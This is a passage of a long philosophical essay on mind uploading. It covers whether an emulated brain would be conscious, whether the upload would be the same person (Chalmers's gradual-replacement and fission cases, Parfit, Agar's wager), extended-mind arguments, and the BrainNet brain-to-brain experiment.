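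One of Seth's arguments concerns energy. A digital program gives the same result on any suitable machine because the hardware keeps correcting its errors, so that a 1 remains a 1. Geoffrey Hinton has called this "immortal" computation, since the program can outlive the machine. Because such computation uses a lot of power and brains use very little, Seth infers that if brains compute at all, their computations are "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them. This is a good reason to doubt that a brain runs software as a laptop does. It may not rule out an upload, since a program might reproduce the same processes using much more electricity. Seth accepts that ordinary computers could simulate mortal computations, but says that they would be performing different computations and the simulation might not be exact.

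Seth's positive case starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them mainly to control them, for example to keep blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights have shapes and locations. He then argues that the need to stay alive extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, and concludes that living things have no clean division between the processes that matter for experience and the material that carries them out.

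This may well explain why human experience is the way it is, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could have experience. An upload with a simulated body would still predict its simulated heartbeat and become agitated when the prediction failed. Seth would say nothing is at stake for such a system, because its hardware doesn't have to keep itself going. That is a difference between the upload and an organism, but we still need a reason to think it is the one that matters for consciousness.

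In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Johannes Kleiner suggests that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. Seth partly agrees, since he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A person might then be able to upload herself to such a machine, though probably not to ordinary servers.

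Block makes a more limited claim in *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), where he distinguishes roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the mechanism that carries it out. A glass and a biscuit are both fragile because both break when hit, but they break because of different molecular structures. Functionalists think consciousness depends only on roles. Block thinks it may also depend on biological realizers too low-level to appear in a description of the brain's computations. This again denies premise 5, because the roles, and so the person's reports, could remain without the realizers.

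He argues that a sophisticated AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles are what matter, but a worse one if realizers matter, because the animal's nerve cells work much as ours do. People who are confident that a fish feels pain partly because its nerves resemble ours are giving some weight to realizers, so to be consistent they should be less confident that an upload would be conscious.

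### Whether computation needs an observer

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to show that computation cannot produce consciousness without relying on any theory of what does produce it. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not present the findings as his employer's view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

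1. A physical device goes through a continuous series of voltages. It contains no symbols as such.
2. The voltages count as symbols only when someone groups them into a fixed alphabet, such as 0 and 1, and assigns meanings to them.
3. Only a conscious being, which Lerchner calls a mapmaker, can do this.
4. So computation presupposes consciousness and cannot be what produces it.

He illustrates this with a device whose voltages could represent a melody or a stream of share prices, depending on who reads them and not on anything in the voltages themselves.

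Lerchner says that in gradual replacement, a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out the physical processes that experience consists of. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. On his view, the loss of consciousness would be no mystery, because the engineers would have removed its physical basis. He therefore rejects the inference that the same organization must produce the same experience. But he doesn't say what Joe's experience would be like halfway through, so he leaves open whether it would fade or vanish suddenly.

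The argument has a more serious problem, because Chalmers defines functional isomorphs by what their parts cause, not by what anyone takes them to mean. Whether the device's voltages stand for notes or prices, each voltage leads to the next in the same way. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker also chooses how to group the voltages, for example by treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol. But if the next component responds to both voltages in the same way, that is a fact about the component, whether or not anyone reads the device.

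Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because anything hurts. That is true, but a physicist could also explain why a neuron fires without mentioning pain, by describing the charged particles that cross its membrane. If such an explanation ruled out pain in computers, it would rule it out in brains too. Lerchner would say that in a brain the physical process is itself the experience. Perhaps it is, but a functionalist can say the same about the physical process in a computer, and the mapmaker argument gives no reason to treat them differently.

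Unlike Seth, Lerchner does not think consciousness requires life. He allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious, so his view would rule out uploading a mind to a program but not replacing the brain with a suitable artificial material.

### Testing an upload

In 2025 Chalmers, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and seventeen others published *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which proposes looking for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. This could help with a language model, whose organization is very different from a brain's, but it would help less with an upload. A faithful emulation would have every functional feature of the original brain, so it would pass any test based on such features, and theorists who think consciousness depends on biology would be no more convinced that it was conscious.

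The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test that people could take before uploading fully. Surgeons would replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, then ask the patient whether anything was missing from her experience. If she reported losing, for example, the left half of her visual field, and no better chip restored it, that would be some evidence that silicon can't support conscious experience.

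A report that all was well would be harder to interpret, because if the chip did exactly what the neurons had done, she would say she could see even if she could not. A surgeon could put the old neurons back and ask her to compare, but if the chip had also produced the same memories the neurons would have, she would remember seeing normally either way.

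## Whether an uploaded mind would be the same person

Even if engineers could prove that an upload was conscious, someone about to upload herself would still want to know whether she or a new person with her memories would wake up in the computer.

An exact copy of a person can be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organization and so, on Chalmers's view of consciousness, the same kinds of experience. But if someone killed the twin, Chalmers would live on, and if someone killed Chalmers, he would die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. So Chalmers can argue that uploading preserves consciousness because it preserves organization, but the same argument doesn't show that it preserves the person.

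He calls the view that the upload would be the original person optimistic, and the view that it would be someone else pessimistic. If the pessimists are right, destructive uploading kills a person and replaces her with a digital twin. The intelligence explosion doesn't depend on which view is right.

### Theories of identity

Brains replace their molecules all the time, so hardly anyone thinks that people have to keep the same matter to survive. Most philosophers think survival requires some kind of continuity, but they disagree about which kind.

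According to a biological theory, a person survives only as long as her brain or her living body does. She would survive total amnesia but not destructive uploading, because no living part of her would reach the computer.

On a psychological theory of identity, a person survives through psychological continuity, a chain of memories, intentions and other causally linked mental states that connects her over time. A woman of eighty can therefore be the same person as a girl of six whose life she has forgotten, if she remembers being forty and at forty still remembered being six. An upload would continue the chain, so people who hold this theory tend to be optimistic about uploading if they think the upload would be conscious.

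According to a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues her, if it is close enough. People often think about clubs this way. If six former members of a choir start singing together again under its old name, they may count as the same choir if the other thirty have stopped, but not if those thirty kept singing together.

Chalmers is more sympathetic to the psychological theory than to the biological one, but he has no settled view, because two arguments about a man called Dave lead to opposite conclusions.

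### BioDave and DigiDave

Yesterday a scanner recorded Dave's brain without harming it, and a computer is now running the result. There are two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who is in the computer. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends. Most people would say that DigiDave has no right to the house, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not. The argument for pessimism then runs:

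1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 2 is plausible because the scan, the program and the computer could be the same whether or not the original brain is destroyed. It is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn a copy in another room into Dave.

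A closest-continuer theorist can deny premise 2. While BioDave exists, he continues Dave more closely than DigiDave does, but if the scanner destroys the brain, DigiDave has no competitor. Suppose the scanner sometimes fails to destroy the brain. DigiDave would then have to find out what had happened in the next room to know whether he was Dave, even though what happened there made no difference to his own mind or history. Many people think a person's survival can't depend on a fact like that.

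The philosopher Diane Proudfoot makes a related objection in a 2012 essay on software immortality. She argues that if a backup would be a mere copy when other backups existed, it is a mere copy even when it is the only one, because it has no better claim to be the original than the others that technicians might have made.

An optimist could instead deny premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave exists. But BioDave's claim to be Dave is at least as good, so he must be Dave too. If both are Dave, they are the same person. Yet BioDave may later have a toothache while DigiDave is enjoying a game of chess, so they can't be the same person.

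Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which two later people have equal claims to be the original person. In the usual example, surgeons put the two hemispheres of a brain into different bodies, where each keeps working and retains many of the original person's traits. The original person is not identical to either, but one can say that he survives as both. If Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, he has no reason to fear destructive uploading, which would leave him with one continuation instead of two.

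A problem with this reply is that if Dave survives equally as both, it is no longer clear why BioDave should get the house. A pessimist can also say that the two claims are unequal because only BioDave has Dave's brain, but a psychological theorist would consider that irrelevant.

### A hundred months

In the argument for optimism, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same work, until no living brain remains after 100 months. Daveₙ is the person after *n* months, and Dave₀ is Dave himself.

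1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 only applies the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. A pessimist therefore has to deny premise 1 and say that in some month the engineers end Dave's life. If replacing 1% of a brain, or some 860 million neurons, seems enough to do that, the engineers can replace one neuron at a time instead. The pessimist then has to say that replacing one neuron can kill somebody. Neurons also die naturally, so we would have to wonder whether losing one had already killed us without our noticing.

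Pessimists can reply that small changes can add up to a loss that no single change causes, as Mogensen suggested about consciousness. Perhaps survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99% of whatever survival requires, and the losses compounded, about 37% would be left after 100 months. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a person could survive by 37%. He also sees no reason to think that Dave is slowly dying rather than living throughout. If Dave were slowly dying, he points out, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would be slowly killing us too.

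A biological theorist has a reason to treat Dave differently from someone whose brain replaces its own molecules, because that person has a living brain the whole time, whereas Dave starts with one and ends without one. On the biological theory, Dave stops existing somewhere in between, even if there is no exact moment when he does. The argument makes this conclusion uncomfortable, because Dave notices nothing and keeps planning for his retirement, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

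Chalmers adds an argument from experience. Suppose Dave stays awake while his neurons are replaced a few at a time. No single replacement interrupts his consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next and forms a single stream from beginning to end. The person who had that stream at the beginning therefore still has it at the end. Chalmers regards this continuity as an extremely strong reason to say that someone has survived, especially when their memories and character also continue.

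If Dave can survive a replacement that takes 100 months, he can presumably survive one that takes a few hours, and then a few minutes. As the engineers work faster, they approach instant destructive uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once. So the case for gradual uploading seems to extend to destructive uploading:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant destructive uploading.
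3. So he survives instant destructive uploading.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist should deny premise 2 and say that the intermediate stages carry Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one. People commonly say this about the ship of Theseus. If sailors replace its planks one at a time, it remains the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from new planks, they have made a second ship. Speed seems to matter for many ordinary things. A choir of forty that replaces two singers a year is still the same choir after twenty years, but if all forty left one evening and the organizer hired strangers, it would arguably be a new choir.

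A pessimist could appeal to a physical difference between gradual and instant replacement. A neuron takes roughly a millisecond to pass on a signal. If the engineers replaced Dave's brain over an hour, at about 24 million neurons a second, nearly every new device would exchange signals with living neurons before those neurons were replaced too. If they did it in a ten-thousandth of a second, hardly any would. So activity could pass from the old brain to the new parts in the hour-long procedure but not in the instant one. The pessimist would still have to explain why a person's survival should depend on this kind of transfer. Chalmers is also wary of the comparison with ships, because we can more or less decide what counts as the same ship, while our own survival seems to be a deeper matter.

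Gradual uploading normally leaves only one candidate for being Dave, but it could leave two. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone collecting the old planks of Theseus's ship and putting them back together. Suppose the engineers keep Dave's neurons alive and reassemble them in another body. After 100 months there is a silicon Dave whose consciousness was never interrupted and a living Dave with all the original neurons. Anyone who says silicon Dave is the original has to explain what the other one is, much as in the case of BioDave and DigiDave.

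Chalmers concludes that he does not know which view of destructive uploading is correct. He is instinctively optimistic, but would hesitate before undergoing the procedure. He is reasonably confident only that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were carrying on in an increasingly slow biological body.

Chalmers would also prefer to become more intelligent gradually. An upload who wanted to keep pace with AI++ might need a completely different kind of mind. He thinks the original person could survive this if engineers changed one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before.

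### Jumps and double uploads

Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that a person could survive even gradual uploading. One of their arguments is that destructive uploading would make a person jump through space. She might be in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States at the next, without passing through the places in between. They suggest that objects do not move like this, at least if an object is something that underlies its properties rather than a bundle of them.

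Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample. Yale moved to New Haven early in the eighteenth century, and he imagines the move happening by decree, so that the university was in one town and then immediately in another. It could even have existed briefly in both places or in neither. Electronic databases also move from one computer to another without crossing the space between them.

These examples show that some objects can jump, but they are less helpful about people. Yale is in New Haven because everyone agrees to treat it as being there, but a patient's survival of an operation doesn't depend on whether her doctors agree that she survived. Nobody minds whether a database file on a new computer is the original or a copy, but a person considering uploading wants to know which they would be. Chalmers asks what the relevant difference is between universities and people. Schneider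 and Corabi can't answer that people are fundamental, nonphysical things, because they mean their argument to work for materialists as well. They could answer that a university's identity is partly a matter of convention and a person's is not.

They also think that gradual uploading involves a jump, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into existence. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because if the person changes location at all, she does so one neuron at a time. His reply depends on each device taking over from its neuron immediately, as it does in his version. If the engineers instead recorded Dave's neurons over 100 months and switched on the program only at the end, there would be a moment of assembly, and the process would be an ordinary scan done slowly.

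In their other argument against gradual uploading, Schneider and Corabi suppose that engineers upload one person to two places. If gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, they say, it could produce two continuous streams, but one person can't become two.

Chalmers questions whether this could happen in the way they imagine, because a gradually uploaded system stays connected to the original brain throughout. Suppose engineers replace each neuron with two devices, one in Boston and one in Chicago. If only the Boston devices send signals back to the brain, the Chicago ones are a backup and take no part in the person's thinking. If both sets send the same signals and either would be enough, they form a single system with redundant parts. The engineers could eventually cut the link and leave two independent systems. Chalmers would call that fission and compare it to slowly dividing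 someone's brain while she is awake. He says uploading raises no difficulties beyond those fission already raises.

He seems right, but that makes gradual uploading less special than it first appeared. Disconnecting a cable in Chicago may determine whether it preserves identity or only the looser kind of survival that fission allows.

### People as patterns

Many people who hope to upload themselves think that a person is a pattern, a view that *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) discusses. Kurzweil has compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream, which remains even though the water constantly changes. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that he would continue if the process in his head and body did, whatever machinery carried it out. On this view, a destructive scan should be harmless if it captures the pattern accurately.

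Schneider objects that a person, unlike a pattern, can't be in two places at once. She discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005), whose hero, Jake, has a dangerous brain condition and pays for a copy of his mind in an artificial body. The copy wakes up with Jake's pattern, but Jake also wakes up in his old body, as ill as before. A defender of the pattern view could add that a person's pattern has to follow a continuous path through space and time. That would explain why Jake is still the man with the illness, but it would also mean that he could not survive by being scanned and sent to a computer.

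*Synthese* published a paper that states the general form of this objection, *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025):

1. If you could survive uploading, technicians could make several digital versions of you.
2. You cannot literally become several people.
3. So you cannot survive even a single upload.

Even if a person could not be several uploads at once, she might still be the same person as a single upload. Some patients have lived on after surgeons removed or disconnected one hemisphere of the brain. If surgeons could keep both halves alive in separate bodies, each resulting person would have a good claim to be the patient, and she could not be both. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that real patients with one working hemisphere do not survive their operations. Optimists can reject the same inference about a single upload, though a biological theorist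 will answer that the patients, unlike the upload, kept part of their living brains.

Optimists can also reinterpret premise 2. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that when a person divides, there were two people all along who shared one body until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, nobody becomes two people. But Dave cannot tell before the scan which of the two he is, and it is odd that the number of people sharing his body now should depend on whether a technician scans him next week.

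Another possibility is that a person is like a novel. *Middlemarch* exists in thousands of copies, and burning one does not destroy the novel. If Dave is like a novel, BioDave and DigiDave are two copies of him. This avoids the contradiction, but it offers little comfort to BioDave if he is about to die. He may be glad to hear that another copy of Dave exists, but that does not prevent his own death.

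Chalmers raises a similar difficulty for reconstructive uploading from records. Suppose that he and his perfect twin each leave a brain scan, and the scans are identical. Uploads made from the two scans would be indistinguishable. It is hard to see how choosing one scan over the other could determine which person wakes up, although a defender can say that an upload made from Chalmers's scan is Chalmers because it is causally connected to him.

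Proudfoot also compares hope for digital immortality with religious belief in resurrection, and suggests that fear of death may explain the attraction of both. She accepts that this doesn't show the singularity hypothesis is false. Heylighen, the critic of disembodied AI, liked the comparison but complained that fine distinctions between senses of "the same" have no practical significance for scientists. Those distinctions would matter in practice, however, if BioDave and DigiDave both claimed the same bank account.

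### If identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of this debate, used fission to argue that we are wrong to care so much about identity:

1. If surgeons transplanted only your left hemisphere and it worked normally, you would survive. The same is true of your right hemisphere.
2. If they transplanted both, there would be two later people with equally good claims to be you.
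3. You cannot be identical to both, and nothing makes you one rather than the other, so you are neither.
4. But your relation to each of them is just as good as it would have been if the other transplant had failed.
5. A double success cannot be as bad as death. So what matters in survival is not identity but this relation, which Parfit called relation R.

Relation R consists of psychological continuity and connectedness. Parfit did not discuss uploading, but his argument applies to it if the upload is conscious. Someone who accepts the argument can admit that DigiDave is not identical to Dave and still say that Dave loses nothing important. The argument is weakest at line 1. Biological theorists can point out that a transplanted hemisphere is living brain tissue, which the surgeons preserve in every version of the case and a destructive scan does not.

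Chalmers considers two more general views. One is the further-fact view, on which we could know every physical and mental fact about Dave and DigiDave at each moment and still not know whether Dave had survived. Chalmers calls this deep kind of survival "Edenic", after the Garden of Eden. If it exists, he thinks gradual uploading very probably preserves it, because the stream of consciousness continues. Destructive uploading might or might not preserve it, and it might be hard to find out through science or philosophy.

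On the deflationary view, there is no such further fact to discover. Dave and DigiDave stand in certain causal and psychological relations, but the usual biological relation is missing. Uploading then seems nearly as good as waking up in the morning, but only because waking up doesn't involve Edenic survival either. Chalmers thinks biological continuity might have some value of its own, which would make destructive uploading slightly worse than an ordinary night's sleep.

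By 2012 Chalmers leaned somewhat towards an extreme form of the deflationary view. He argued that once we give up Edenic survival, it is hard to say why any remaining relation to a later person should give us a reason to care about that person in the special way we care about ourselves. He admitted that he could not stop caring in this way. On this view, if people came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their biological futures, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

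In *She won't be me*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore accepts that nobody survives from one moment to the next, and finds the idea liberating. She says each body produces many short-lived selves, which resemble one another because they share its memories, habits and skills. She still has reasons to care about later selves. When deciding whether to drink a last glass of wine, she considers the person who will have the headache, as she might consider anyone else. She can also want a later self to finish her article.

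Blackmore's view would remove much of the fear of uploading, but also the usual reason for wanting it. If the woman who wakes up in my bed tomorrow is no more me than a stranger is, I can't hope to escape death by moving to a computer, though I could still want someone with my skills and plans to carry on my work. She doubts that uploading is likely and expects people to merge gradually with their machines.

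*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that enthusiasts for uploading need two incompatible theories of personal identity. Their usual reason for wanting to upload makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond psychological or physical patterns, because otherwise survival doesn't matter in the way people think. But their usual reason for believing that uploading is possible requires identity to be just a matter of those patterns.

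This is a good objection to anyone who moves between the two without noticing. But Chalmers shows that someone can believe in the further fact and still hope to survive uploading, if a continuous stream of consciousness ensures survival. This reply works for gradual uploading. A defender of destructive uploading would have to guess that the further fact accompanies psychological continuity even when the stream breaks.

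The philosopher Barry Dainton treats continuity of consciousness as central to a person's survival. Because people survive dreamless sleep, he extends the idea to allow for gaps, and calls the result C-continuity. Roughly, your last conscious state before sleep and your first on waking are C-continuous if they would have belonged to a single stream had you been conscious in between. On Dainton's view, Dave survives gradual uploading because his stream of consciousness, or at least his capacity for one, is never broken, but he does not survive destructive uploading because nothing in between could have sustained a stream.

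Chalmers tentatively raises two doubts about Dainton's view. First, one stream of consciousness could perhaps belong to different subjects at its beginning and end, though that sounds strange. Second, what would have happened if Dave had stayed awake might not show what happened while he slept, because keeping him awake could itself have changed who was there in the morning. These doubts do little to weaken the practical advice that follows from Dainton's view, which is to choose gradual uploading over a destructive scan.

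### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that it is not sensible to risk uploading when philosophers can't agree on whether people would survive it. He models his argument on Blaise Pascal's wager about belief in God, and calls it Searle's Wager because the risk he has in mind is that Searle is right and computers cannot think.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and can think | Searle is right: the upload cannot think |
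|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements |
| You upload and destroy your brain | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | You are dead |

Agar thinks that even people who reject Searle's argument should be modest enough to give its conclusion a probability well above zero. He suggests that a 20% chance that Searle is right, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. People who can upload will probably also have much better medicine, so they may be giving up a thousand years of healthy life rather than the last few months of an illness.

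A 20% chance that uploading means death does not by itself settle whether to upload. Let a long biological life be worth 1, death 0, and a successful upload *V*. With an 80% chance of success, uploading is worth 0.8 × *V* on average, which is better than refusing if *V* is more than 1.25. Agar therefore also needs to show that life as an upload would not be much better than the best biological life. He can add that averages are a poor guide when the loss is this serious, since few people in good health would accept a one-in-five chance of dying tonight in return for living ten times as long.

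His table leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. For a person concerned with her own survival, that is as bad as the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the upload is conscious, and a 60% chance that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of surviving is 48%, and *V* would have to be more than about 2.1. Pigliucci would put the chance lower still. According to the IEET summary of his 2014 reply to Chalmers, he is much more pessimistic than Chalmers about both consciousness and survival.

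Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide action, because too many actions carry that risk, such as crossing the road to buy better bread. John Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) follows the exchange between Levy and Agar, which began with Agar's book *Humanity's End*. Levy's objection defeats the claim that any risk of death is too much. It has less force against Agar's 2011 article, in which he accepts that a tiny probability of death might not be enough and relies on a substantial one.

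Agar's reasoning also applies to gradual uploading. He would let people replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process visual information, but thinks they should stop well before the parts responsible for conscious thought. Chalmers disagrees and would allow the whole brain to be replaced.

Agar says the wager comes out differently for someone who is dying. A patient with terminal cancer has little to lose, so even a small chance of surviving as an upload might be worth taking. Some people already face a similar choice when they arrange to have their brains frozen. If technicians one day revive the brain itself, Chalmers thinks that would be like waking from a long coma. If they only scan it, all the doubts about destructive uploading apply. They might also run several uploads first and revive the brain later. An optimist could regard this as fission, while a pessimist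 would say that only the revived patient was the original. Chalmers suggests that people who have their brains frozen should consider these possibilities when they leave instructions.

### What people think

The PhilPapers survey of 2009 asked 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. As Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is survival, and 31% towards the view that it is death. Their theories of identity made a large difference:

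| Theory of identity | Share of all respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

In its 2020 survey, PhilPapers asked about uploading, described in *Survey questions* as "brain replaced by digital emulation", and whether it is survival or death. In *Survey Results*, just over half of those who answered chose or leaned towards death, and a little over a quarter towards survival. PhilPapers warns against comparing these results directly with those of 2009, because it surveyed a different population. The question also combines consciousness with identity, since a philosopher who thinks an emulation would have no experiences would presumably answer "death" whatever her theory of identity. It also doesn't specify whether the replacement is sudden or gradual, and Chalmers's confidence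 depends on that distinction.

Researchers studying the general public have mostly asked whether people find uploading morally acceptable. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues found that people who knew more science fiction approved of it more, as did people who were more anxious about death. Religious people approved of it less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Someone could approve of uploading without expecting to survive it, so these studies don't show what most people believe about identity.

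*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* asked respondents how much they cared about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload, and 43% claimed to care just as much as they did about themselves today. People who answer a survey on cryonics are hardly typical, though. The survey's author found the result baffling and wondered whether these respondents would be as willing to take a 1% chance of dying now as a 1% chance of that simulated person dying in 200 years.

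## Whether minds can be joined into a network

People who doubt they would survive a scan might still hope to keep up with intelligent machines by connecting their brains to computers or to one another. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that people will extend their brains with layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud", or simulated neurons running in distant data centres. He expects this to give them millions of times their natural computing power by about 2045. He calls this merger the Singularity, so he uses the word differently from Chalmers.

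Kurzweil thinks tiny robots will make the connection in the 2030s by travelling through the capillaries to the brain, according to a review in Business Standard. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* page, he predicts that AI will then be an extension of people, not their competitor. He told the radio programme Science Friday that phones already do something similar but are "a little slow" because people have to type.

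Kurzweil's main evidence is the falling price of computing. He calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, a doubling roughly every 16 months. This is evidence only about computers. The brain has not changed since 2005, and the connection between brains and computers has improved much more slowly than computers have.

Joining minds can mean very different things. A woman who does her accounts on a calculator is one person with a tool. A hundred engineers who email one another about a design are still a hundred people, even if none of them could have produced it alone. If two brains were connected so closely that a single subject saw and felt with both, two subjects would have become one. Kurzweil predicts that brains will be connected to AI, which requires only a person with a very good tool.

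### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. According to a footnote, they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed this, so Chalmers was the less convinced.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for a player, most people would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat turning the shape on the screen differently.

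Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides what she does. They point to four features of the case:

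- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically when he reads it.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether a belief has to have the last feature.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can constantly affect a mental process without being part of it. A pianist adjusts her touch to the piano, but the piano is not part of her nervous system. Clark and Chalmers can answer that Otto's notebook does more than affect his memory, since it does the job his memory used to do. The intelligence explosion doesn't depend on who is right, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and Otto reaches the museum whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

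None of this requires two subjects to merge. Otto's notebook feels nothing, and Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may depend only on what happens inside the head. They also think another person could play the notebook's role. A waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite dishes, and one member of a very close couple might remember things for both. The waiter and the customer would still have separate experiences.

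### Keeping up by extension

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers counts brain implants and technologically extended minds as artificial. He also fixes the human level at today's standard, so enhancing people doesn't raise it. A person enhanced beyond that level would therefore count as AI+, his term for artificial intelligence above the human level. She might then start an intelligence explosion by finding better methods of enhancement than anyone had found before. But Chalmers suspects that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage", because the brain's speed and structure would limit what the whole system could do.

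Suppose a woman's AI assistant writes a 100,000-word analysis in one minute. If she reads 250 words a minute, she needs almost seven hours to read it. She could keep up by accepting its conclusions unread. This would make the assistant a better candidate for part of her mind, since Otto also accepts his notebook automatically. But Otto had judged each entry before he wrote it down, whereas the woman would be relying on conclusions she had never considered. It would be more natural to say that the assistant was keeping up and she was following its advice.

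Kurzweil could reply that his virtual neurons would do some of the understanding as well as the calculating, so she wouldn't need to read anything. This would remove the bottleneck, but nearly all her thinking would take place in a data centre, with her brain contributing perhaps a millionth of it. The doubts about uploading would apply to her too, because whether she was conscious of those thoughts, and whether they were hers, would depend on what the simulated neurons could do.

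### The network and the people in it

Vinge thought that a large computer network and its users might together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. Lanier criticized this way of thinking in his 2006 essay *Digital Maoism*. He argued that the internet is valuable because of the other people on it, and that treating the network as an entity with something to say devalues them. He granted that crowds can do well when the answer is a single number, such as a price, but thought that individuals still had to frame the questions and check the results.

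Lanier is right that a good result from a group is no evidence that the group has a mind of its own. But a network could still outperform its members without one. A large laboratory regularly produces work that none of its scientists could have done alone, and an intelligence explosion requires nothing more than that. His objection is stronger as a moral one. If people came to think of a network as a superior being, its owners could ask users to give up their privacy or wages for its benefit, even though the network might have no interests.

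### What brains have sent to one another

Several teams have sent information directly between brains. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, connected people in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris, in which they had to decide whether to turn a block upside down before it landed. Each round worked like this:

1. Two Senders saw the block and the gap it had to fill. The Receiver, in another room, saw only the block.
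2. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate". Activity in the visual part of the brain follows such a flicker, so electrodes on the scalp could show which light the Sender had chosen.
3. A computer turned each choice into a magnetic pulse at the back of the Receiver's head. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate". A weaker pulse produced no flash.
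4. The Receiver made a decision and entered it by looking at one of two similar lights.

The Senders then saw what the Receiver had done and could send a correction in a second round. The five groups averaged 13 of 16 blocks right (81.25%), compared with 50% for guessing. The software made one Sender in each group unreliable by sending the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 games, and the Receivers learned to trust the other Sender.

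Each choice could carry at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the Receivers' decisions reflected the Senders', and found 0.336 bits for the reliable Sender and 0.051 for the unreliable one. They estimate the statistical bias in these figures at about 0.045 bits and call it negligible, though it is nearly as large as the figure for the unreliable Sender.

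Reading a Sender's choice took 10 seconds, so even the reliable Sender conveyed no more than about 0.03 bits a second. Safety rules slowed communication further by requiring eight seconds between pulses. Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of each of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second, over a thousand times as much. The two figures measure information differently, but saying "turn it" over the telephone would have taken a Sender less than a second.

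The Receivers saw a flash and knew what it meant, but they did not see what the Senders saw. An on-screen prompt told them which Sender the pulse came from. The experiment is an achievement in sending signals without muscles, but the participants were still separate people exchanging messages.

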